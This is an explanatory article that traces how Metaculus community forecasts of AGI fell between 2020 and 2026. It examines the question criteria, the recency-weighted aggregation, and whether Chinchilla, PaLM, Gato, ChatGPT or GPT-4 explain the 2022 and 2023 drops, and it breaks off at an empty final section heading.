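# Did ChatGPT cause the big drop in Metaculus forecasts of AGI?

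## What Metaculus asks about general AI and how it combines the answers

Metaculus is a forecasting website whose users have been estimating since 2020 when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI has no agreed definition, so each Metaculus question sets its own written criteria for it. During 2022 and early 2023, the users' estimate moved many years closer. ChatGPT cannot have caused the steepest fall, which came in April and May 2022, because OpenAI did not release the chatbot until 30 November 2022. It may have caused a smaller fall in early 2023. A popular account nevertheless credits ChatGPT with the overall change. How to interpret either fall depends on what the users were forecasting and how many of them must change their forecasts to move the date that Metaculus displays.

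### A forecasting site without bets

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which opened to the public in 2015. Anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, and the site combines the forecasts into one. Writers often call it a prediction market. For example, the *Metaculus Question* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, describes the AGI forecast as a "crowdsourced prediction market question".

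Metaculus is not a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the probability. Metaculus users don't buy or stake anything. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they mostly want to be right, to learn and to have fun. Metaculus' *FAQ* acknowledges some similarities to a market. But Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, wrote in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets* (2023) that markets exist to find a price and traders want a profit, whereas Metaculus forecasters mainly cooperate.

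In a prediction market, one trader with enough money can shift the price in a minute, and can profit by doing so when the price lags behind the news. On Metaculus, each person has one standing forecast and nobody earns money by correcting the crowd, so the AGI date moves as people submit new forecasts. Many have little reason to hurry back to a question that may stay open until 2199.

### The two questions

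Metaculus has two main questions on general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479, the "weak question") opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (question 5121, the "strong question") opened on 23 August 2020 and has harder tests. People usually quote the strong question's date as the Metaculus forecast for AGI, and in 2022 its title was still "Date of Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring AGI*, published by the futurist site Transpolitica in June 2022, reproduces both sets of criteria, each of which has four tests.

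| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type | A two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test, such as Winogrande | On a broad question-and-answer test, a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | At least 90% on the interview-level problems of the APPS programming benchmark, counting only one answer per problem |
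| Action | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours' worth of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do each part |

In a Turing test, human judges converse with a machine and a person and try to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind, and its silver prize was reserved for a program that could pass for human in typed conversation. "Adversarial" means that the judges ask hard questions and try to unmask the machine. The word appears only in the strong question's criteria, but Metaculus administrators have read the Loebner test as adversarial too, with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023),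 a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, therefore ranks it the hardest of the weak question's four tests. Judges can also identify a commercial chatbot in a way that has little to do with intelligence, by asking for something its terms of service forbid and getting a polite refusal.

Winograd questions require common sense. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy, though grammar alone does not settle this. The strong question instead uses MMLU, a test that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built from questions in many academic and professional subjects. Metaculus has since relaxed this criterion. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question from February 2026 keeps the required 90% average but drops the 75% minimum for each subject.

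Both questions require a single system to pass all the tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the strong question, reproduces this requirement in full. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or name the parts of the model car while assembling it. A developer cannot meet the requirement by simply combining a game-playing program with a chatbot. It is debatable how much else the requirement excludes. Critics have pointed out that one neural network, trained separately on each test, might well qualify without being general in any interesting sense. Some forecasters have nonetheless treated the requirement as a serious obstacle. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* one trader bet against, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system.

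Because the tests are cumulative, the date of AGI is the date a system passes the last of them. A better chatbot is direct evidence about the conversation test and fairly direct evidence about the knowledge and programming tests. It is evidence that a robot can assemble the small parts of a Ferrari only to the extent that progress in one area predicts progress in another. A forecaster who applied the criteria literally and expected the car test to be passed last therefore had only this indirect reason to change the date when ChatGPT appeared. People disagree about how many forecasters apply the criteria literally. Some readers of the forecast think forecasters mostly do, and complain that the public takes "AGI" to mean something much grander than passing the four tests.

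Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey that used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which covers only machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. Neither Metaculus question requires nearly as much. A system could pass all four of the strong question's tests and still be unable to run a kitchen or manage a building site, or it might do these things only at a price no employer would pay. Conversely, software that took over all office work but could not control a robot would transform the economy without resolving the strong question.

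A public demonstration of all four abilities can settle the strong question without a formal examination. So can a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before anyone judged that it had passed.

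### From many forecasts to one date

A Metaculus user forecasts a date by drawing a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates. The user moves sliders to set the curve's peak and width, and can blend up to five curves. Some of the probability may lie beyond the end of the permitted range. From the curve, Metaculus calculates a median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, and two quartiles, the dates by which the user gives the event a 25% and a 75% chance of happening.

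To turn many curves into one, Metaculus proceeds as follows.

1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person.
2. It ranks these forecasts by age, from 1 for the oldest to n for the newest.
3. It gives each forecast a weight that grows with its rank. Users who have analysed the site give the weight of the forecast at rank k as proportional to e^√k.
4. It combines the weighted curves into one curve for the whole community.

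The community forecast is the median of that combined curve. Newspapers quote this date but seldom include the quartiles. In early 2025, the strong question's median was April 2030 and its quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038, so the community gave a one-in-four chance to dates more than eight years after the median.

These weights do not depend on a forecaster's skill. Metaculus staff call the community forecast a "time-weighted median", and an expert and a first-day visitor who submit within a minute of each other count almost equally. Transpolitica wrote that sites of this type favour contributors with good reputations, and Metaculus did publish a separate figure that took account of past performance, the Metaculus Prediction, until November 2024.

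The weighting seems not to have changed since 2022. The November 2026 FAQ gives the rule of thumb that on a question with n forecasters, roughly √n of them must submit or update a forecast to change the result substantially. Forum users quoted the same rule in nearly the same words when the AGI forecast had only a few hundred participants. Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically unless their owners renew them, by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime. For a question that runs from 2020 to 2199, that is about 18 years, so by default a forecast from 2022 will still be active in the late 2030s.

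The rule strongly favours recent forecasts. Suppose a question has 298 forecasters and 17 of them revise their forecasts today. Those 17 are less than 6% of the participants, but under the e^√k formula they now hold about 41% of the weight. The newest 22 forecasts hold half of it. The 149 people with the oldest forecasts are still included in the count of forecasters on the page, but together they hold less than 0.5% of the weight and have almost no effect on the date.

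Now for the effect on the date, with invented numbers. Suppose the combined curve gave a 30% chance of AGI before 2035 and a 50% chance before 2045, so that the community forecast was 2045. The 17 revisers have just read some startling news, and each gives an 80% chance to AGI before 2035. If the other 281 are still, as a group, where the community was, the new chance of AGI before 2035 is

0.59 × 30% + 0.41 × 80% ≈ 50.5%

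and the community forecast jumps to 2035, ten years earlier, although 281 of 298 people have done nothing. The 17 do have to agree with one another, and rather firmly. If they gave only a 50% chance to AGI before 2035, the combined figure would rise to about 38% and the date would move by less than ten years. If half of them had found the news alarming and the other half had found it overblown, the date might hardly have moved. So √n is roughly the number of people it takes to shift the forecast when they lean the same way, and no guarantee that it will shift.

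The AGI question actually had 298 forecasters when one observer noted that almost enough new forecasts had arrived in a single week, and that the median had gone from 2043 to 2039.

In June 2022, shortly after the steepest fall, Transpolitica recorded 239 forecasters on the strong question and 497 on the weak one. The rule of thumb gives about 15 people for the strong question and 22 for the weak. In December 2026 Metaculus showed about 1,900 forecasters on the strong question, for which the rule gives 44. The 239 forecasters in June 2022 had made 581 forecasts since the question opened, or about 2.4 each, which suggests that many had forecast only once. If thirty of them had updated their forecasts over a few days, after a striking announcement or a widely read blog post, those thirty would have held about two-thirds of the weight.

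The thirty could also have been newcomers, and their share would have been only slightly smaller, at about 63%. The community forecast can therefore fall by years without anyone changing their mind, because new forecasters expect AGI sooner than earlier ones do. This is a composition effect, and readers can't distinguish it from a change of opinion by looking at the displayed date alone.

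## The dated record of the forecast from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus plots the history of the community forecast on each question's page, but many people who discuss that history work from memory or someone else's chart, and some attach the wrong date to a figure. Forecasts that someone copied down on the day are better evidence. Enough of these records exist to follow the weak question almost hour by hour in April 2022, and the strong question less closely.

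In the tables below, "years remaining" is the time from the date of the reading to the forecast date. If a source gives only a year, the count runs to the start of that year.

### The weak question

*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (The Decoder, 2023), an AI news article, puts the forecast for the weak question at 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had made predictions. The date fell to 2032 or 2033 later that year. On 8 February 2021, Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) recorded a median of 2036, with quartiles of 2029 and 2059. The forecast then moved later, and one reader of the chart put its peak at 2047, in October 2021.

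By early April 2022 the forecast on the weak question stood at about 2042. David Johnston, a forecaster on the question, recalled that level a few weeks later in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). The forecast then fell sharply, and on 12 April Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reported 2036. Leong called this the forecast for AGI without specifying the question, but the figure must belong to the weak question, since the strong one still stood at 2045 eight days later.

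By 18 April 2022 the forecast was 2033. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and noted that it had cut the wait from 20 years to 10. He added that the forecast had also been 2033 in 2020, and so the first week's fall mostly undid the rise of 2021. The forecast then moved to dates it had not reached before.

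After reading Alexander's post, the blogger Bill Benzon began logging the forecast in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). At about 2 p.m. on 19 April the forecast date was November 2032. It moved to 14 June 2032 in less than three hours and to 6 February 2032 by early the next morning, a fall of nine months in under sixteen hours. Over the following day it moved by only a week. Forum users connected a second fall, in May, with Gato, a new DeepMind model. By 19 June the date Benzon recorded was 9 January 2029.

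Even people trying to predict the forecast did not expect this drop. A separate Metaculus question, opened in July 2020, asked what date top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. It opened five weeks before the strong question, so it presumably concerned the weak one. When it closed on 26 April 2022, after the first plunge, its 81 forecasters expected the answer to be May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040, but it turned out to be June 2030. Some of those 81 forecasts may have been a year or more old, which would make the error less surprising.

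Benzon returned to the page on 9 December 2022 to see whether ChatGPT, released on 30 November, had moved the forecast. The forecast then stood at 30 October 2027, and Benzon's answer, in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), was "If so, not by much." Benzon's previous reading, from July, was 21 March 2029, but the forecast had already fallen by 31 October, for which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a report on a forecasting tournament, gives 2028. The forecast therefore fell by between two and fourteen months from 31 October to 9 December, and ChatGPT was available for only the last nine days of that period.

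Nine days is a short time to judge by, given how Metaculus combines forecasts. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported on 24 March 2023 that the forecast for the weak question was a little over two years away. The time remaining had therefore fallen by more than half since Benzon looked, although the forecast date had moved earlier by only about two and a half years.

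| Date of reading | Weak question | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | The Decoder, looking back |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 15 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Early April 2022 | about 2042 | 20 | commenter on Jotto999, looking back |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022, 2 p.m. | November 2032 | 10.6 | New Savanna |
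| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 | New Savanna |
| June 2022 | October 2028 | 6.3 | Transpolitica |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 | New Savanna |
| 22 June 2022 | 5 March 2029 | 6.7 | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | just over 2 | Leong |
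| By 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | The Decoder |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1 | Metaculus |

The Decoder's article carries no date of its own here, but the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist group, reposted it on 18 July 2023.

### The strong question

The strong question's level before spring 2022 is important, but it is the least certain part of that question's history. The most specific figure is mid-2057, from The Decoder. The article dates it to "a year ago", meaning mid-2022, which is impossible because Transpolitica recorded April 2038 that June. The article also gives October 2042 as the weak question's forecast from about a year earlier, which matches that question's level just before the April 2022 plunge. If the writer took both figures from the same part of the two charts, the strong question stood at mid-2057 in early 2022.

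In spring 2023, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Leong's 2023 post downloaded the strong question's history, plotted it with code by Rylan Schaeffer and fitted a straight line. On average, the forecast had moved 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend continued, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. However, the line fitted the data poorly. It implies a forecast of about 2040 for late March 2023, when the actual forecast was about 2033.

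Another commenter explained this by noting that the points formed an upside-down V, with the forecast moving later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply in 2022 and 2023. A line fitted to the data from 2022 onward fell by 16 forecast years per calendar year and put the arrival of AGI at 31 October 2023. Both lines' predicted dates passed with the question still open, so the lines failed as predictions, but they are more useful as summaries of the past. Extended back to 1 January 2022, the steeper line gives a forecast of about 2053. That is close enough to The Decoder's figure of mid-2057 to make it believable, especially since a single line fitted through a sudden fall tends to start too low.

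One commenter was puzzled that the top of the V seemed to lie around December 2021, because the AI results that might explain a fall only began to come out around February 2022. Someone replied that the data are too noisy to fix the turn to a particular month, and that some forecasts made in early 2022 were for later dates than those made in late 2021. This seems right. The forecast on the weak question may well have started falling before April 2022 too, from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2042, but that drop of five years in six months was much slower than the drop of ten years in a fortnight. Another commenter, who distrusted the straight lines, instead described the history as a slow rise, one very steep revision in early 2022 and a noisy, roughly flat stretch afterwards.

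80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice charity, puts the 2020 median even later, at 50 years away, or about 2070, but gives no month. The forecast cannot have stayed near 2070 for long if it then drifted later through 2021 and reached only 2057. The line through the whole history starts at about 2054. Perhaps 2070 was a brief reading from the question's first weeks, when few people had forecast.

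The record is more reliable from April 2022. On 20 April a commenter answering Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) listed a median of 2045, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067. By June the median was April 2038, and it hardly moved over the summer. The "about 2039" in Epoch AI's review of AI timelines dates from 11 October 2022, when the question had 314 forecasters, though it could be mistaken for a figure from early 2023. Hadshar gives 2040 for the end of October. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, also gave 2040 for November 2022, and wrote that the community's timelines had shortened by about a decade that spring.

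There are few records of the forecasts between the release of ChatGPT and late March 2023. One undated comment on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* puts the strong question at 2038, eleven years after the weak one, which implies about 2027 for the weak question. Those dates fit the winter of 2022–23 better than the preceding summer or the following spring. If the comment dates from that winter, the strong question's forecast had moved only two years from its November level by then, and most of the early 2023 drop came afterwards. The comment is not in the table because its dating is a guess.

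| Date of reading | Strong question | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, month unknown | about 2070 | 50 | 80,000 Hours, looking back |
| Early 2022 (probable) | mid-2057 | 35 | The Decoder, looking back |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 23 | commenter on Gaensbauer |
| June 2022 | April 2038 | 16 | Transpolitica |
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | 16 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17 | Hadshar |
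| November 2022 | 2040 | 17 | Max Roser |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 | Leong |
| By 18 July 2023 | October 2031 | 8 | The Decoder |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2031 | 6 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4 to 4.5 | Metaculus |

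### How large the two drops were

The drop from mid-2057 to April 2038 is 19 years, nearly twice Roser's decade. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the chart was noisy and someone reading it by eye would be more likely to judge the general level before the fall than its highest point. A drop from around 2050 to November's 2040 would match Roser's decade. Roser may also have had both questions in mind, since the forecast for the weak one fell by ten years in April alone.

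Readings that people recorded at the time show a smaller fall than either figure. The forecast was 2045 on 20 April and April 2038 in June, a fall of about seven years. But the forecast on the weak question had already fallen by ten years by 20 April, and the forecast on the strong question probably also moved in the same fortnight. Seven years is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the full drop was probably between 10 and 19 years.

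The table compares both versions of the spring drop with the early 2023 drop. In the table, the spring drop runs from early April to the end of June 2022, and the early 2023 drop runs from the release of ChatGPT to 24 March 2023.

| | Spring 2022, from mid-2057 | Spring 2022, by Roser's decade | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the forecast date | 19 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| Time taken | under 3 months | under 3 months | just under 4 months |
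| Average speed, in forecast years per month | about 7 | about 4 | about 2 |
| Years remaining | 35 to 16 | 26 to 16 | 17 to 10 |
| Share of years remaining lost | 54% | 38% | 41% |

The spring drop was larger in calendar years and faster on average on either version. As a share of the time remaining, the result depends on the starting point. With Roser's decade, the two drops are about equal. With mid-2057, the spring drop is larger, though the second catches up if the count continues to July 2023. By then the forecast was October 2031, and the years remaining had fallen from 17 to 8. Each drop then roughly halved the time remaining, but the second took more than seven months to do so.

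The share is useful because a median far in the future moves a long way in response to a small change of opinion, since forecasters spread their probability thinly over distant decades. Epoch AI's reading from October 2022 gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2039 and 63% by 2050. That is about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2039, but only about 1.2 a year between 2039 and 2050. Shifting a given amount of probability would therefore move a median in the 2040s about twice as far as one in the 2030s. Some of the difference between the 19-year and 7-year drops comes from this, rather than from forecasters being more surprised in the spring.

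### The forecast since 2023

After July 2023 the forecast on the strong question settled for a while, and in February 2025 it stood at 4 April 2030. By late 2025 it had moved to 2033, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, interprets the change as forecasters putting off a date they had got wrong. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from 26 February 2026 still shows April 2033. The forecast date had therefore moved three years later in twelve months, and the predicted wait for AGI had grown by two years. 80,000 Hours found that the lower quartile also moved later, from 2027 to 2029.

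Most of that reversed within months. By some point between mid-May and late October 2026, the date was back to 8 November 2030. The time remaining had fallen from about seven years to a little over four, or by about 40%, which is similar to the percentage fall in early 2023. But the forecast date had moved by less than two and a half years, and part of the fall came from time passing. When the forecast date is this close, the percentage exaggerates the change, much as the number of calendar years did when the forecast was in the 2050s.

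The range of the forecast has also narrowed, either because forecasters agree more closely or because each is more certain. In April 2022 the lower and upper quartiles of the strong question were 35 years apart. In the latest reading they are March 2028 and October 2036, less than nine years apart.

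## What moved forecasters in spring 2022 and in early 2023

DeepMind, Google and OpenAI presented four AI systems between late March and mid-May 2022, and commentators have linked all four to the spring 2022 drop. A release can explain a drop only if it came first, and it explains more if it brought AI closer to passing one of the tests in the Metaculus questions. The four systems differ a good deal in their timing and in their relevance to those tests.

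### Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla came first, at the end of March. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, to learn how best to use a fixed amount of computation. Developers had been putting most of any increase in computation into bigger models, but the experiments indicated that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task.

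Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, the question-and-answer test in the strong question, where Gopher had scored 60.0%. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted the best score any system would reach by certain dates. Their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023, so Chinchilla was more than a year ahead of their forecast. Its score was still far below the required 90%, and it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On Winogrande, the common-sense test in the weak question, Chinchilla scored 74.9%, below the 90% threshold that a program trained specially for the test had already passed.

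Google announced PaLM, a model nearly eight times the size of Chinchilla, on 4 April. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests, some of them Winograd-style. Given eight worked examples, it solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a model that had trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator. PaLM also matched a specialist programming model after training on a fiftieth as much Python code. These results made AI seem likely to pass the weak question's mathematics test and the strong question's programming test sooner, although the weak question requires reading SAT problems from images of the pages and PaLM worked only with text.

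The Chinchilla and PaLM results were more striking together than separately. On 12 April, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) calculated in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that Google could have used PaLM's computing power to train a better model, about a quarter of the size, on four times as much text. Forecasters who read this learned that one of the world's best language models was inefficiently built, and that its successor could improve on it without more computing power.

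DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April, makes images from written descriptions. Neither question includes a drawing test, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, that DALL-E 2 was an important step towards AGI, because a general system would have to connect words with images. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) reports more modest technical results. People who compared DALL-E 2's pictures with those of GLIDE, a slightly older OpenAI model, found GLIDE's a little more photorealistic and DALL-E 2's much more varied. DALL-E 2 also had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube. It may have changed forecasters' general sense of how fast AI was moving, but it gave them little evidence about any particular test.

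Gato appeared on 12 May, too late to have contributed to the April drop. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes it as a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. It handles all of these tasks the same way, turning words, images, button presses and joint movements into sequences of tokens and predicting what comes next. None of the individual skills was remarkable. The paper reports average human scores or better on 23 Atari games, not including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and describes the dialogue as rudimentary. Gato had also learned from recordings of skilled play, whereas the weak question requires a system that can learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours.

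Gato was relevant to the requirement that one system pass every test. David Johnston, who was forecasting on the weak question, explained his revision in a comment on Jotto999's post of 20 May. He had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, and Gato led him to change his forecast to 2026. His main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine "wordy things" with game playing in a single system, as DeepMind then did with Gato. He had thought that if researchers found that combination dull, the question might stay open for years after all the separate abilities existed.

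This is a good reason, but it is specific to the weak question. The strong question also requires a single system, but a forecaster who expected the model car to be the last test passed would have had less reason to change their forecast after Gato, because stacking blocks is much easier than assembling a model Ferrari. Johnston is also only one forecaster. The weak question's forecast fell by a further three years between late April and June, so Gato could explain at most about three years of the drop.

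### Other explanations from April 2022

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten before Gato appeared, doubted that the releases were big enough to explain the drop. They seemed to him no more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five results as exciting in the previous decade. If a result this big arrives every two years or so, forecasters should already expect the next one, and its arrival should not halve the expected wait for AGI.

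Alexander's doubt is convincing for DALL-E 2 but less so for Chinchilla, whose MMLU score beat written forecasts. Part of that result was no longer surprising by April, however, because in December 2021 Gopher had already passed the forecast for June 2022. MMLU is also one of the tests in the strong question, and Alexander was discussing the weak one.

Alexander's alternative explanation was an information cascade, in which people treat one another's opinions as evidence and end up counting a single judgement many times. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had published "MIRI Announces New Death With Dignity Strategy" on LessWrong. In it he wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander thought the post contained nothing new about timelines but that its emotional tone had strongly affected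 readers. Many AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent.

That precedent is rather small. On a curve like the strong question's in October 2022, a three-point shift moves the median by up to about three years, whereas the weak question had fallen by nine or ten. Yudkowsky's post may have had a stronger effect than the debate. Johnston's comment gives the idea some separate support, since he said he tends to defer somewhat to the community. If many forecasters do the same, any fall will lead to further falls, whatever started it. Alexander did not claim to know whether panic moves forecasts.

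The drop might also reflect a change in who was forecasting. Under Leong's post of 12 April 2022, the economist Basil Halperin noted that the weak question had gone from 284 forecasters to 354 in a month, and another commenter counted about 60 arrivals in the last few days. This explanation is plausible because recent forecasts get more weight. If the 70 newcomers had made the 70 latest forecasts, they would have held about 87% of the weight under the e^√k formula, and the community forecast would have been close to their median whatever the other 284 people thought. If 70 existing forecasters had updated over the same days, the newcomers would still have held about half the weight.

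A composition effect, where the forecast moves because new people join, is not necessarily a mistake. Halperin pointed out that in a real-money market, a new trader's opinion is as informative as an old trader's change of mind. The commenter who counted the 60 arrivals was less sure this held on a site with no money at stake, where people might give an early date to show which group they belong to. The newcomers could have read the papers carefully or followed the crowd. The likeliest reasons for them to arrive that week were the releases and the alarm on LessWrong, and a composition effect is compatible with either cause.

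The remaining objection was that little had happened, because the date had only returned to its 2020 level. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, wondered if forecasters had moved the date later because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, then moved it back when PaLM looked like its equivalent. If so, the April 2022 drop corrected unusually late forecasts from 2021.

This does not explain why the weak question's forecast fell further after 20 April. It also fails for the strong question, because no known forecast from 2020 is close to the June 2022 forecast of 2038.

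### Data that would separate the explanations

A record of every forecast on the question, with its time and an anonymous label for the forecaster, would help separate these explanations. Neither the displayed median nor the number of forecasters can separate them.

With such data, an analyst could recalculate the community forecast using only people who had forecast before April 2022. If it stayed near 2042, the drop came from a change in who was forecasting, whereas a fall to 2033 would mean that existing forecasters had changed their minds. The analyst could then check whether they updated after Chinchilla, PaLM or Yudkowsky's post, although several of these came within about a week and many forecasters had probably seen them all before updating.

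Telling a cascade from a response to evidence is harder, because both involve real changes of mind. Forecasts on narrower questions would help, because someone impressed by Chinchilla should raise their forecast for next year's MMLU score, while someone frightened by an essay about doom has no particular reason to. It would also help to know whether people moved towards the community's date or, like Johnston, well past it.

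### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the early 2023 drop

ChatGPT was a small technical advance. Businesses had been able to use GPT-3 through a programming interface for some time, and PaLM had achieved much stronger results eight months earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, scored 70% on MMLU, barely more than Chinchilla. ChatGPT could not process images, play *Montezuma's Revenge* or control a robot. Forecasters who had followed the research and believed the laboratories' reports had little reason to change their AGI dates when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022.

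But that forecaster had to trust what the laboratories said. DeepMind and Google had not opened Chinchilla or PaLM to the public, and Kahn reported that OpenAI was sharing DALL-E 2 only with a screened group of testers. Outsiders saw benchmark scores and examples that the developers had picked. For this reason, one commenter on Leong's 2023 post disagreed with people who thought everyone should have updated years earlier. The commenter wrote that AGI news had sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct use could show that GPT-4 worked when IBM's Watson had not. By this argument, the public release gave forecasters new evidence even if the technology was old.

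The effect could be large. Take a forecaster whose median in late 2022 was 2039, about the same as the community's. Suppose this person thought there was a 60% chance that the laboratories' claims were sound, and gave AGI by 2039 a 60% chance if they were and a 35% chance if they were mostly hype. The overall chance was then

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 35% = 50%

After a few evenings with ChatGPT, the same person is 95% sure that the claims are sound:

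0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 35% ≈ 59%

Adding nine points to the strong question's October 2022 curve would move the median almost four years earlier. The numbers are invented, but they show how a product with no new abilities could reasonably produce half of the early 2023 drop.

ChatGPT also provided better evidence about conversation, which both questions test. The spring systems had offered little. AI researchers also shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours notes that in a large survey of them, the median date for high-level machine intelligence came 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and takes this as a sign that the success of ChatGPT and similar models had surprised experts too. GPT-4 was also released between those rounds, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to ChatGPT alone.

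The Metaculus record has the same weakness, because the reading of about 2033 dates from 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was a much bigger technical advance than ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that it scored 86.4% on MMLU, within four points of the average the strong question requires. The entire seven-year fall could have happened in those ten days, since the weak question fell by about six years in under two weeks in April 2022. Even if the undated comment that put the strong question at 2038 comes from that winter, the remaining five-year fall could have happened in February because of ChatGPT, or in the week after GPT-4's release.

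Newcomers also make this drop harder to interpret. The counts below come from commenters on Leong's 2022 post, Transpolitica, Epoch AI, the Metaculus question page and 80,000 Hours.

| Date | Forecasters, weak question | Forecasters, strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2022 | 284 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 | |
| June 2022 | 497 | 239 |
| October 2022 | | 314 |
| February 2025 | | 1,499 |
| February 2026 | | nearly 2,000 |

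The strong question gained about 19 forecasters a month between June and October 2022. At that pace, about 70 more would have joined between the release of ChatGPT and 24 March 2023, as many as joined the weak question around its plunge in April 2022. At the average pace from October 2022 to February 2025, about 42 a month, nearly 160 would have joined. Either number of new forecasters could have determined the date if they had made the most recent forecasts. ChatGPT quite possibly brought many of them to the site. If so, it caused part of the drop without changing the mind of anyone already forecasting there. Most of those existing forecasters probably followed AI closely and had the least to learn from ChatGPT.

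Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, published new AGI estimates on 24 January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's (Samotsvety, 2023). According to 80,000 Hours, they expected AGI considerably earlier than they had in 2022. Nearly the same people took part in both rounds, so newcomers can't explain much of the change. ChatGPT may explain it, but most of the members had also read or skimmed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which the group discussed over several weekly meetings. They gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. If they meant the same thing by AGI as Metaculus does, as 80,000 Hours says, they had only caught up with the 29% that the Metaculus community was already giving in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

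## How the drop came to be credited to ChatGPT

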